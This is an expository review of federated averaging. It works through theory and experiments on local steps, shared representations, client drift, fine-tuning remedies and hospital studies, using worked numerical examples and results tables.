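With 5,000 examples each, the clients lose two points of accuracy on their own data, while accuracy on all clients' data rises from 52.5% to about 98%. With 500 examples each, the global model is still better than a local one on all clients' data, but much worse on the local client's own data. Averaging divides the value by 20 regardless of the amount of data, but more data can make the value large enough that the division does little harm. These results are for the simpler classifier with $d=1000$. The theorem for the network assumes that $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, which would be 25 million for 5,000 examples.

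The model also explains part of the participation gap. An unseen client gets the same accuracy as the participants that share its signal, or chance accuracy if none do. If there are ten equally common signals, the probability that none of 20 randomly chosen clients has a given signal is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With 40 clients, it is about 1.5%. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that the gap tends to shrink as more clients take part.

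### Shared signs and local shortcuts

Pan, Huang and Shi (2024), in *Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, extend the theory to clients that all share one signal and each have a second that may be specific to a few of them. They prove that, early in training, the global model learns the common signal in proportion to $K$ and a specific signal in proportion to $\chi_k$. Averaging therefore favours features that work at every client, which should weaken a shortcut that works at only one.

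Suppose 20 hospitals each train the simpler classifier on 100 images, and all share a true sign of pneumonia with a squared length of 4. At hospital A, a scanner mark with a squared length of 16 also always agrees with the label, but at a new hospital the mark appears at random. When A's local model scores an image from the new hospital, the sign adds 400 and the mark adds or subtracts 1,600, so the mark decides the answer and the error is 50%. In the averaged classifier, the sign still adds 400, but the mark adds or subtracts only 1,600 / 20 = 80. The remaining noise has a typical size of 71, so the averaged classifier makes almost no errors.

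This protection fails if the shortcut is common. If six of the 20 hospitals had the same mark with the same link to pneumonia, the mark would count for 480 and outweigh the sign. Chest drains are a common shortcut because many hospitals use them to treat the same conditions.

Averaging also weakens specific features that are useful, so Pan and colleagues combine a global and a local component. They freeze CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text, and clients train only *prompts*, short lists of numbers that go into the text input. Each client has one prompt that the server averages and another that never leaves the client, and the model combines their outputs with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 76.9% with local prompts alone, 78.2% with the global prompt alone and 80.2% with the combination. On photographs of pets, the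 corresponding figures were 87.9%, 88.9% and 92.2%. On three other datasets, the combination beat the better single prompt by less than half a percentage point.

In their theory, the best weight for the local prompt falls to zero when all clients have the same signals. When they increased the number of clients from 5 to 100, the best local weight moved towards zero.

### Why clients take several steps between averages

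Averaging after every local step matches training on the pooled data. Taking more local steps between averages reduces communication, but it can also change which features the model learns.

Bao, Crawshaw and Liu (2024), in *Provable Benefits of Local Steps in Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, constructed data on which averaging at every step fails. Each client has one feature that predicts its label. Some of these features are *confounding*, meaning that the inputs of every client with a confounding feature also contain weaker, reversed copies of all the confounding features. A confounding feature therefore points to the right label at one client and weakly to the wrong label at the other clients with confounding features.

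Suppose there are 20 clients, each with its own feature, and ten of the features are confounding. A client's own feature pushes the weights towards it with strength 1, and each reversed copy pushes the other way with strength 0.0999. At the client itself, the feature grows at a rate of 1 − 0.0999, or about 0.9. If the server averages the gradients after every step, one client pushes the feature up while all ten confounding clients push it down. The average rate is (1 − 10 × 0.0999) / 20 = 0.00005, which is 18,000 times slower. Averaging slows noise memorisation only by a factor of 20, so the network fits the confounding clients' training examples by memorising their noise. Bao and colleagues prove that the network's error on new data from those clients is then close to one half.

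Bao and colleagues also prove that locally trained models learn their own clients' features and have almost no error on new data from those clients. Huang and colleagues prove that local training can fail on a client's own data, but the noise in their setting is much stronger relative to the signal. In their simulation, the signal has length 2 and a noise patch has length of about 32, while in Bao's data the two lengths are about the same. With equal lengths, $n=100$ and $d=1000$, the local value in Huang's formula would be about 100,000 instead of 1.6. The two networks differ, so this number is only a rough guide, but it is far above any plausible threshold. Federated averaging therefore helps a client on its own data when the signal is faint, but local training is enough when the signal is as clear as in Bao's data.

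Neither result means that the local models would work on other clients' data. In Bao's data they could do worse than chance. A model trained at one confounding client learns that client's feature, and another confounding client's inputs contain a reversed copy of it, so the model would tend to predict the wrong label there. Bao and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from how they construct the data.

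Bao and colleagues prove that when the reversed copies are very weak, clients can train alone to the end, average their models once, and get a model with almost no error on any client. Averaging gradients at every step needs many rounds of communication to learn the same features, though the theorem does not show that it would fail given enough rounds. The condition on the reversed copies is probably necessary. With the numbers above, a model that had learned all ten confounding features equally would get +1 from the right one and −0.999 from the reversed copies, leaving only 0.001.

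These theorems do not cover ordinary federated averaging, which has many rounds of several steps each. Bao and colleagues tested ordinary federated averaging on CIFAR-10, with eight clients learning to tell odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. Each client had equal shares of the two labels but a different mixture of the ten original classes. Each method used the same number of training steps, and every model reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training data. The table gives test accuracy for the more heterogeneous of two ways of dividing the data among clients.

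| Local steps between averages | Original images | Images randomly flipped and cropped in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 80.5% | 90.7% |
| 16 | 80.8% | 90.8% |
| 32 | 81.3% | 91.1% |

More local steps improved accuracy, by 3.5 points on the original images and 0.9 points with flipping and cropping. In the division where clients differed less, the gains from 32 steps were 3.1 and 1.0 points. The gain hardly depended on how much the clients differed, which suggests that something other than confounding features contributed to it. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work in which local steps improved test accuracy even when all clients had the same distribution. Averaging at every step also amounts to training on batches eight times as large, which often works best with a larger step size, but they used the same step size for every method.

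In a second experiment, they subtracted a faint version of another client's image from each training image, to imitate the reversed copies. Local steps had a larger advantage when the subtracted image was stronger. This is better evidence for their explanation, because the advantage grew with the interference that the explanation is based on.

Once clients take several steps, taking more may make little difference. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Huang and colleagues, accuracy after one round was 48% with 5 passes over each client's data and 54% with 10 or 15. After 80 rounds, it was between 64% and 65% in all three cases.

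### Learning a representation that new clients can use

Clients may need different final models but still benefit from the same underlying features. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies this with linear regression. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and every client's true answer depends on the input only through the same $k$ combinations of those numbers, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. These combinations are the *shared representation*. Each client has its own list of $k$ weights for them, called its *head*.

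The model has the same two parts, a matrix $U$ for the representation and a vector $a$ for the head. If each client takes one step before averaging, the representation changes as follows:

$$U\;\leftarrow\; U\,(I-\eta\, a a^\top)+\eta\,U_*\,\bar a_*\,a^\top$$

where $U_*$ is the true representation, $\bar a_*$ is the average of the clients' true heads, $\eta$ is the step size and $I$ is the identity matrix. The only new information comes from $U_*\bar a_*$, which is a single direction. Suppose there are two true features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Client A's answer is $f_1$, client B's is $f_2$ and client C's is $f_1+f_2$. The average of the three is a multiple of $f_1+f_2$, so the model learns about the sum and never learns to separate the two features.

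When each client takes two local steps, the first step moves its head towards its own true head. In the second step, client A uses its new head to add $f_1$ to the representation, and client B uses its own to add $f_2$. The average of these changes contains both features. The differences between clients therefore allow the model to learn the whole representation.

Collins and colleagues measure the distance between the learned and the true representation by the sine of the largest angle between them, which is 0 when they match. They prove that with two or more local steps, the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With one local step, in some cases the distance never falls below 70% of its starting value. The positive result assumes that the clients' heads differ in all $k$ directions and that training starts reasonably close to the true representation. It also assumes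 that clients have exact gradients, as if they had unlimited data, so it does not address noise memorisation.

A simulation with 40 clients, $d=100$ and $k=5$ confirmed this. Averaging at every step reached a point where small changes could not lower the average loss. Federated averaging with two local steps did not reach such a point, but its model had the lower error after fine-tuning on a new client's data. So a model can be worse on the average loss and still be a better starting point for a new client.

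Collins and colleagues tested whether this carries over to image networks. They trained on clients that each had 500 CIFAR-100 images from a few of 80 classes, then fine-tuned the model on new clients whose images came from the other 20 classes. Federated averaging with 50 local steps between averages clearly beat averaging after every step, with the same total number of local steps. It also did better when the new clients had CIFAR-10 images. The experiment compared two ways of combining clients, so it does not measure how much either would gain over a new client training alone.

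### How much a client gains from a shared representation

A client that knows the representation has to learn only $k$ numbers instead of $d$. Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, calculate how much this saves when data are limited. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a new client with $n$ examples has an error of $\sqrt{d/n}$ if it trains alone. If it joins $M$ clients that hold $N$ examples in total, its error is

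$$\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{M d k^2}{N^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The first two terms come from errors in the shared representation, and the last comes from errors in the client's own head. The table uses the sizes from Collins and colleagues' simulation and assumes that each of the 40 clients has 100 examples.

| New client's examples | Error alone | Error when joining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
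| 100 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The missing constants make the individual numbers unreliable, but the pattern follows from the formula. A client with few examples gains a lot from the shared representation, but a client with many does better alone because its own data are more informative. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about federated averaging itself. It defines a client's *federation gain* as the lowest error the client could guarantee alone divided by its error in the federation. A client with fewer examples than dimensions gains if the clients are similar enough, and the more data it has, the more similar they must be.

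Niu and colleagues have clients send averages calculated from their data, unlike in federated averaging, so their formula shows what collaboration can achieve but not what averaging weights will achieve. They also find that, for a fixed total amount of data, the error rises if clients have fewer than about $k$ examples each. This qualifies the advice to prefer many small clients to a few large ones.

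### When local steps make no difference

Local steps cannot change the features of a linear model, because its inputs are fixed. Zhu, Vardhan and Mazumdar (2024) prove in *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models* that federated averaging of linear models reaches the same solution as pooled training. For regression, they assume that the model has more weights than all clients together have examples. The distance to the pooled model then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, even if every client trains to convergence in each round. If clients have more examples than weights, the average of fully trained local models generally differs from the pooled model.

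For classification, if some linear model can classify every client's training data correctly and the step size is small enough, the global model approaches the direction of the model trained on pooled data, whatever the number of local steps. Convergence can be very slow. The bound on the gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the total number of local steps, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 only halves it.

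Very wide networks behave in a similar way. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* proves an upper bound on how far clients' models move apart in a round. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width. At infinite width, federated averaging gives the same model as pooled training with the same number of steps. But the weights of such a network barely move from their starting values, so it does not learn new features. The gains that Bao and Collins describe depend on learning features and could not occur in such a network.

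The result for linear models applies to clients that keep a pretrained network frozen and train only its last layer together, because the model they share is linear. These clients can choose the number of local steps to save communication without expecting that choice to change which features the model uses.

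## When averaging fails or its gains are lost

Averaging can fail during training because the average of several good networks may be a bad one. Even when averaging works, a client can lose much of the benefit when it later fine-tunes the global model on its own data.

### Two good models with a bad average

Lucchetti and Völp (2026), in *CovFedAvg*, construct a case with two clients and one rule, $y = 2|x| + 0.3$. Client A has only positive values of $x$ and client B only negative ones. Both train the model

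$$f(x)=u\,\max(x,0)+v\,\max(-x,0)+b$$

in which $u$ sets the slope for positive inputs and $v$ the slope for negative ones. Both slopes start at 0. Client A learns $u=2$ and $b=0.3$ but never changes $v$, because none of its inputs reach that part of the model. Client B learns $v=2$ and leaves $u$ at 0. Each model is perfect on its own client's data. Their average has $u=v=1$, which is half the right slope on both sides, and its mean squared error is 0.37 at both clients.

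Setting $u=v=2$ fits both clients' data perfectly, so the two datasets do not conflict. Client A could set $v$ to any value without changing its predictions on its own data, so its good solutions form a line. Client B's good solutions form another line, and the two lines cross at $u=v=2$. Averaging one point from each line misses that solution unless both points are already there.

This is a simple case of client drift. The averaged model suits neither client, but it still does better on other clients' data than a model trained on one client, because A's model has an error of about 1.5 on B's data.

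In this example, more rounds recover the loss. In round two, A starts from $u=v=1$, raises $u$ to 2 and leaves $v$ alone, while B does the reverse. The new average is 1.5 for both slopes, and the error falls to 0.09. Each round halves the remaining gap between the slopes and 2. With 20 clients that each have a feature no other client has, a round would close only a twentieth of the gap, and halving it would take 14 rounds.

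### Drift that more rounds do not cure

Rounds of averaging sometimes converge to a model that doesn't minimize the clients' average loss. Suppose two clients with equally many examples share a model with a single weight $w$. A's loss is $\tfrac12(w-6)^2$ and B's is $2(w-2)^2$. B's loss rises four times as steeply from its minimum, so the average loss is lowest at $w=2.8$, close to B's minimum at 2. With a step size of 0.2, a local step moves A's weight a fifth of the way to 6 and B's weight four fifths of the way to 2.

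| Local steps per round | Where the rounds settle | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 3.61 | 4.02 |
| Very many | 4.00 | 5.00 |

With very many steps, both clients reach their own best value, and the server averages 6 and 2 to get 4. The weights the clients send no longer reflect how much B's loss rises away from its best value. Each further round starts from 4 and ends at 4.

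Lucchetti and Völp prove a bound on how far one round of $E$ local steps can end from $E$ pooled steps. For small step sizes $\eta$ it is roughly

$$\eta^2\,\frac{E(E-1)}{2}\,\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} L_k\,\delta_k$$

where $L_k$ limits how fast client $k$'s gradient changes as the weights move, and $\delta_k$ is the largest difference between that client's gradient and the average gradient. For $E=1$ the bound is zero, since a single local step matches a pooled one. From the second step on, each client computes its gradient at a different point, so the differences between clients no longer cancel in the average. In the example, two local steps from $w=2.8$ end 0.19 away from the pooled answer, and the bound is 0.32.

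### How much drift costs on recorded data

Federated averaging can work even when clients differ. Lucchetti and Völp trained small networks on two recorded datasets that divide naturally into clients. In one, the clients are 15 people with smartphones, and the test set comes from nine other people. In the other, the clients are batches of readings from the same set of gas sensors in different periods, and the task is to identify the gas.

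The study compared plain federated averaging with two alternatives. In CovFedAvg, the method it proposes, each client keeps its trained model, and the clients search together for a shared model that each can reach from its own along a path of low loss. The server then keeps the candidate with the lowest training loss, and the candidates include the previous global model and the plain average. In the control, after each averaging, the clients take 15 gradient steps on everyone's data, exchanging gradients at every step. The scores below are for the smaller of two networks and give recall in percent, averaged over classes and then over test clients.

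| Test data | Federated averaging | CovFedAvg | Extra pooled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, nine new people | 91.6 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| Gases, same periods as training | 88.9 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| Gases, two later periods | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

On the activity data, the extra pooled steps added less than half a point, so drift cannot have done much harm there. On the gas data from the training periods, they added 2.8 points, or 3.8 with the larger network, though some of that gain may come from additional training rather than from undoing drift. The worst-off gas client gained the most, from 56.6% to 64.5%. The comparison has no local models, so it cannot show whether those clients were better off federating.

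The extra pooled steps beat CovFedAvg in all eight combinations of task and network size, but they need 15 exchanges of gradients per round, compared with three for CovFedAvg. All three methods scored about the same on the two later periods, where better averaging would have helped little.

### Damage that builds up with depth

Averaging the weights of deep networks is not the same as averaging their outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Client A has the weights 2 and 0.5, and client B has 0.5 and 2. Both networks return the input unchanged, but the averaged network multiplies it by 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56.

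Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, measured this effect layer by layer. They used three image collections in which each client has one visual style, such as photographs, sketches or cartoons, with 500 training images per client. The models ranged from a small convolutional network to a vision transformer. Clients trained for 50 rounds, making ten passes over their data in each. Zhu and colleagues compared each client's model just before averaging with the global model just after, testing both on that client's data.

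Their main measure is the within-class share of the variance, which is the variance of a layer's features around their own class's mean, divided by the total variance. Suppose a feature takes the values 1.9 and 2.1 for one class and −1.9 and −2.1 for the other. The within-class share is 0.01 / 4.01, or 0.2%, and the classes are easy to separate. If averaging turns these values into 0.5 and 1.5 for one class and −0.5 and −1.5 for the other, the share rises to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. A second measure, alignment, compares the directions in which the class means differ with the directions the next layer's weights respond to.

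Local training lowers the within-class share, especially in deeper layers. Averaging raised it again in every architecture tested, with a larger relative rise in deeper layers. Losses compound from layer to layer, so if each layer passed on 90% of the useful difference between classes, ten layers would pass on about 35%. Averaging also reduced alignment, most of all between the last features and the classifier.

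The averaged features were still more useful at other clients. Zhu and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each network's features. A client's model before averaging did well on its own style and worse on the others, while the averaged model did much better across styles. So averaging can lower a client's accuracy on its own data while improving the features for other clients.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that client drift is the root cause of the drop. The distance between the weights before and after averaging tended to shrink with depth, except in the classifier, while the distance between the features grew. This is good evidence that the size of the weight changes doesn't predict the damage well. Drift is still part of the explanation, though, because averaging identical client models would change nothing.

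The damage was smaller in networks with shortcut connections, which carry earlier features past later layers, than in the same networks without them. Starting from pretrained weights also reduced it, as did retraining only the classifier on the client's data for ten passes. With the total amount of training held fixed, more local passes between averages made the drop at each averaging larger. This is consistent with the gains from local steps that Bao and colleagues found, because they measured the final model's accuracy, not the drop at each averaging.

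### Image results with mixed gains

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested their theory on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and five collections of digits. The CIFAR clients differed in their mix of classes. Each digit client had one collection: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), postal digits (USPS), computer-generated digits, or MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M). According to the appendix, they tested each model on its client's private test data, so every figure below is the percentage accuracy on a client's own data, averaged over five runs.

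| Clients' data | Local | Global | Similarity-weighted | Local normalisation | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight classes each | 20.1 | 40.2 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random mixtures | 38.6 | 33.1 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes each | 6.6 | 14.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-100, random mixtures | 7.0 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| MNIST | 94.4 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
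| SVHN | 65.3 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| USPS | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| Computer-generated digits | 80.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| MNIST-M | 77.8 | 76.9 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 82.0 |

The global model beat local training in six of the nine rows and lost on CIFAR-10 with random mixtures, SVHN and MNIST-M. The largest loss, 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, is smaller than the 7.1-point standard deviation of the global model's score over the five runs. The loss on MNIST-M is under one point. Federation made almost no difference on the digits overall. The five columns average 82.6% for local training and 82.7% for the global model, although the published table lists 82.0% for local training.

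The gains on CIFAR should also be read with caution, because the local models had barely learned anything. They scored 6.6%, and guessing among 20 equally common classes would score 5%. The increase to 14.0% is large in relative terms, but it starts from a very low score.

### Averaging mainly with similar clients

The similarity-weighted column comes from a method that gives each client its own average. After local training, client $k$ computes a *prototype* for each class, which is the mean of the features that its network extracts from its examples of that class. It joins the prototypes into one long list $p_k$. The server then weights client $k'$ in client $k$'s average by

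$$s_{k,k'}=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_k,\,p_{k'})/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_k,\,p_i)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour similar clients. Suppose there are three clients, and the first has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.9 with the second and 0.1 with the third. At the default $\tau=1$ the weights are 43%, 39% and 18%, so the dissimilar client still has a sizeable say. At $\tau=0.1$ they would be 73%, 27% and almost nothing.

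Federated averaging helps a client on its own data only if enough others share its signal. A client that averages only with those others always meets this condition, so the theory predicts a gain. In the simulation with groups of one, three, six and ten clients, Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each client averaged only within its group. The table gives the error on a client's own new data for the simpler classifier from the earlier sections in that set-up, with 100 examples per client.

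| Clients with the same signal | Average over all 20 | Average within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | almost 0% |

The client on its own returns to the 10% error of local training, and the others gain. But a model averaged only within its group learns none of the other groups' signals, so its error on their data is 50%. The closer the weights come to pure grouping, the more the result resembles local training for a larger client. The image experiments measure only accuracy on each client's own data, so they cannot show how large this loss is.

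### Keeping normalisation layers local

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a feature's mean, divide by its spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. If a feature averages 10 at one client and 0 at another, the global model subtracts 5, which is wrong for both. The method FedBN leaves these layers out of the averaging, so each client keeps its own.

Huang and colleagues found that local normalisation alone improved accuracy more than similarity weighting in all four CIFAR rows and on average over the digits (85.2% against 84.7%). Adding similarity weighting to it raised accuracy by a further 0.5 to 4.1 points on CIFAR and 1.7 points on the digits. Local normalisation is therefore the first remedy to try for a client that mainly wants better accuracy on its own data. An unseen client has no normalisation layers of its own. It can compute means and spreads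 from its unlabelled inputs, but it would need labels to train the scale and shift.

### How fine-tuning undoes the gain

Local fine-tuning minimises the local loss, which does not change if the model loses a feature that only other clients need. The weights for such a feature may survive for a while, as $v$ would in the two-client example if A continued training from the shared solution. But training also changes parts of the network that every client uses, memorises noise in the client's examples, and lowers the scores of classes the client lacks.

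In the simpler classifier, memorised noise alone can do harm. With 20 clients that have 5,000 examples each and no signals in common, the global model has an error of 2% on every client. Client A then fine-tunes by adding some fraction of its own local classifier to the global one.

| Fraction of A's classifier added | Error on A's new data | Error at another client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
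| 0.1 | almost 0% | 5% |
| 0.5 | almost 0% | 22% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 34% |

The other clients' signals stay as strong as before, but A's noise overwhelms them. A little fine-tuning gives A nearly all of its benefit and reduces coverage only slightly, but further fine-tuning does more harm than good. Missing classes make this worse, which is why accuracy across all clients collapsed after fine-tuning in the Hussaini study when each client had only two classes.

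### Training the last layer first

When fine-tuning, a client can protect the shared features by first training only the last layer, with everything else frozen, and then training the whole network. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that penalises moving far from the global weights. Each client fine-tuned the global model for 15 passes over its data. Each cell gives accuracy on the client's own data, then average accuracy on the other clients' test sets, in percent.

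| Clients' data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a penalty | Last layer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from five sources | 91.2 / 67.9 | 92.1 / 81.4 | 91.2 / 82.8 |
| Objects in different styles (DomainNet) | 64.9 / 42.5 | 67.2 / 56.1 | 68.5 / 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, a different distortion per client | 54.5 / 44.2 | 61.8 / 53.6 | 63.6 / 55.4 |
| CIFAR-100, a different distortion per client | 20.1 / 14.5 | 27.4 / 20.0 | 32.6 / 25.4 |
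| Faces (CelebA) | 90.6 / 73.8 | 93.7 / 81.1 | 93.2 / 83.3 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 76.2 / 76.3 | 76.4 / 76.6 | 77.6 / 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, strong label skew | 87.2 / 16.7 | 89.8 / 17.4 | 90.2 / 17.7 |

Where the images differed between clients, training the last layer first kept 10 to 15 points more accuracy on other clients' data, without lowering accuracy on the client's own. The penalty achieved most of this gain on every dataset except CIFAR-100, so changing the order of training is not the only way to get the benefit. On the X-rays, all the methods did about equally well. Accuracy there was the same on the client's own data as on other clients' data, which left little room for fine-tuning to do harm.

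Under label skew, the remedy gained only one point on other clients' data. This is expected, because training the last layer lowers the scores of any classes missing from the client's data.

Chen and colleagues explain this by *feature distortion*, the average distance between the features that the global and fine-tuned models extract from the same images. Among models fine-tuned on DomainNet, those with more distortion tended to lose more accuracy on other clients' data. Training the last layer first still did better on other clients' data when the local training loss was the same for both methods, so its advantage does not come simply from fitting the client's data less closely.

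Their theory uses a linear model, $y=V^\top Bx$, in which all clients share the features $B$ and each client also relies on one feature that the others ignore. The global model starts with the right features but gives no weight to the ones that only a single client uses. In ordinary fine-tuning, the first step changes both $V$ and $B$ to reduce the error, which mixes the client's own feature into the shared ones. If the client fits $V$ first, the error disappears before $B$ can change.

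The paper also states a theorem that, after one full step, training the last layer first never gives a higher loss over all clients than ordinary fine-tuning. In the paper's model, this seems to hold only for large steps. With ten clients and a private feature of weight 1, the global model starts with an average loss of 0.5. Fitting the last layer completely to one client raises the loss to 0.9, while a small step of ordinary fine-tuning leaves it close to 0.5. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

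### Adapting only as far as the data allow

Lin and colleagues address label skew, where the previous remedy fails. Their method, FedGRC, never fine-tunes the network. The clients train a shared network, with extra terms in the loss that pull each class's features towards common references, and then freeze it. The server computes the mean feature list $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ over all clients. Client $k$ shifts that mean towards its own mean $\mu_c^{(k)}$ by an amount that depends on $n$, its number of examples of the class:

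$$\tilde\mu_c^{(k)}=\mu_c+\frac{n}{n+m_0}\big(\mu_c^{(k)}-\mu_c\big)$$

The classifier assigns a new image to the class with the nearest shifted mean, using a distance that accounts for how much features normally vary within a class. The constant $m_0$ acts like a number of imaginary examples located at the shared mean. If $m_0$ were 20, a client with 180 examples of a class would move 90% of the way to its own mean, and a client with 5 examples would move 20%. A client with no examples would keep the shared mean, so the classifier could still predict the missing class. That class's score for a given image would not change, but some images previously assigned to it might now be closer to another class's shifted mean.

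The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and extreme label skew. BTFL, which had the highest own-data accuracy, combines predictors using weights it sets from the test inputs. The last column is F@25, a measure from Lin and colleagues' protocol that shows the worst-off clients' weakest results.

| Method | Own data | All classes equally weighted | F@25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 44.8% | 45.0% | 21.8% |
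| BTFL | 89.5% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| FedGRC | 73.8% | 73.1% | 63.9% |

FedGRC's lower own-data accuracy probably comes from treating all classes as equally common, when a client under extreme skew sees mostly one or two. A client that is confident about its class mix could adjust for it, but would make more errors on the rare and missing classes. On the overhead images from 135 clients, where skew is less extreme and the images also differ in appearance, FedGRC scored best both on own data (89.1%) and across all classes (87.1%).

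Replacing the classifier is not enough if the features are poor. On CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues tried six replacement classifiers on features from plain federated averaging, and overall accuracy stayed between 33% and 35%, about the same as with the original last layer. On features from FedYoYo, a method that trains on differently altered versions of each image and corrects for unequal class sizes, the same six classifiers raised accuracy from 35% to between 49% and 52%. So part of the damage from label skew in federated averaging is in the layers below the last one, and refitting the classifier cannot repair it.

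FedGRC also requires clients to reveal more. For each class, a client sends its number of examples and the sum of their features. It also sends a matrix that describes how the features vary together. If a client has only one example of a class, the sum is just that example's features, so a hospital with a single case of a rare disease would send the server a description of one patient.

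## Checking the gain in hospital studies

Hospital studies measure the gain from federated training on real patient data, and their results depend heavily on study design. A fair study keeps at least one whole hospital out of training to serve as an unseen client. It scores the local, federated and pooled models on the same test sets. It also includes a run in which the local and federated models train on the same number of examples, because a federated model trained on four times as much data may score higher for that reason alone.

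The run with equal sizes helps explain a gain, but a hospital with 15,000 images usually can't collect 60,000 to train alone. The comparison at the real sizes matters more when the hospital is deciding whether to join federated training.

A study of patients on ventilators shows why models should be compared on identical test sets. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, used five intensive-care databases to predict whether a reduction in ventilator pressure would last. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.81 and the federated model 0.74, but some or all of this gap may come from how the scores were calculated. The 0.81 comes from the test patients of all sites combined, while the 0.74 is the average of separate scores at each site. A model can raise a combined AUROC just by recognising the site,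 as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The clients also combined decision trees instead of averaging network weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about federated averaging.

### A small hospital joined to a very large one

In *FedMann*, Sommers, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few federations in which the institutions really kept their data apart. The clients were the US Veterans Affairs (VA) healthcare system, with 4,887 patients, and Boston Medical Center, with 261. All the patients had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A logistic regression on eight variables, such as age, cancer stage and distance from the hospital, predicted which of them would not receive the recommended first treatment. The table gives AUROC.

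| Model | Boston patients | VA patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boston alone | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| VA alone | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Federated | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The federated model did not beat either client's own model in AUROC on that client's patients. Both the federated model and the VA's own model did much better than Boston's model on VA patients. The average weighted each client by the size of its dataset, so Boston's weight was about 5% and the federated model was nearly the same as the VA's. With equal weights, the federated model's AUROC on Boston patients rose from 0.68 to 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

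The Boston test set had only about 105 patients, of whom about 25 had missed the recommended treatment. The 95% interval for the difference between the federated and local models runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so the true difference could be a sizeable gain or loss. Federation may also have helped Boston in a way that AUROC does not measure, because the federated model's probabilities were nearer to the true rates than the local model's, which were too low and too close together. However, the average squared error of the probabilities was the same for both models.

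When Boston trained the federated model further on its own patients, the model still scored 0.69 to 0.70 on VA patients. Fine-tuning hurt the deep networks in earlier sections far more, but this model has only 29 weights. The data agreements did not allow pooling, so there was no pooled model to compare with.

### Thirty small clinics, tested at 18 others

Trottet, Doenz and colleagues come closer to a fair check in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (2026). They used records from clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda, where staff use a decision-support tool when treating sick children. They trained on 30 clinics with at most 500 patients each and kept 18 others out of training. The models predicted eight diagnoses, including malaria and anaemia, from 30 variables.

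Their own method, FedMoDN, has a small network for each variable, which updates a running summary of the patient, and one for each diagnosis, which predicts the diagnosis from that summary. Each clinic trains only the networks for the variables and diagnoses it records, and the server averages each network over the clinics that trained it. The study compared FedMoDN with an ordinary federated network, a model trained on pooled data, and local models. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a model finds most cases with few false alarms. Random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the share of patients who have the diagnosis.

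At the 18 outside clinics, FedMoDN scored 0.80, the ordinary federated network 0.77, and the pooled model lower than both. On new patients from the 30 training clinics, FedMoDN only matched the pooled model. The federated and pooled models all clearly beat the local ones.

At one clinic with very few cases of malaria or anaemia, the local model did not learn that a malaria test indicates malaria or that haemoglobin indicates anaemia. It relied instead on implausible variables, such as a stiff neck. FedMoDN learned both links because other clinics had enough cases.

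Trottet and colleagues suggest that the federated models beat the pooled model outside the training clinics because averaging adds noise to the updates and gives every clinic equal weight, which keeps the model from fitting the largest clinics too closely. They did not test this hypothesis. If a pooled model trained with equal weight for each clinic performed as well as the federated models, the weighting would explain the gap, and federation would not be needed for the benefit. The explanation is also less plausible here than elsewhere, because no training clinic had more than 500 patients.

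The significance tests for the gap are limited because they compared five versions of each model, trained on overlapping parts of the same data. They measure how much the result varies with training, but not how much it would vary from one group of clinics to another.

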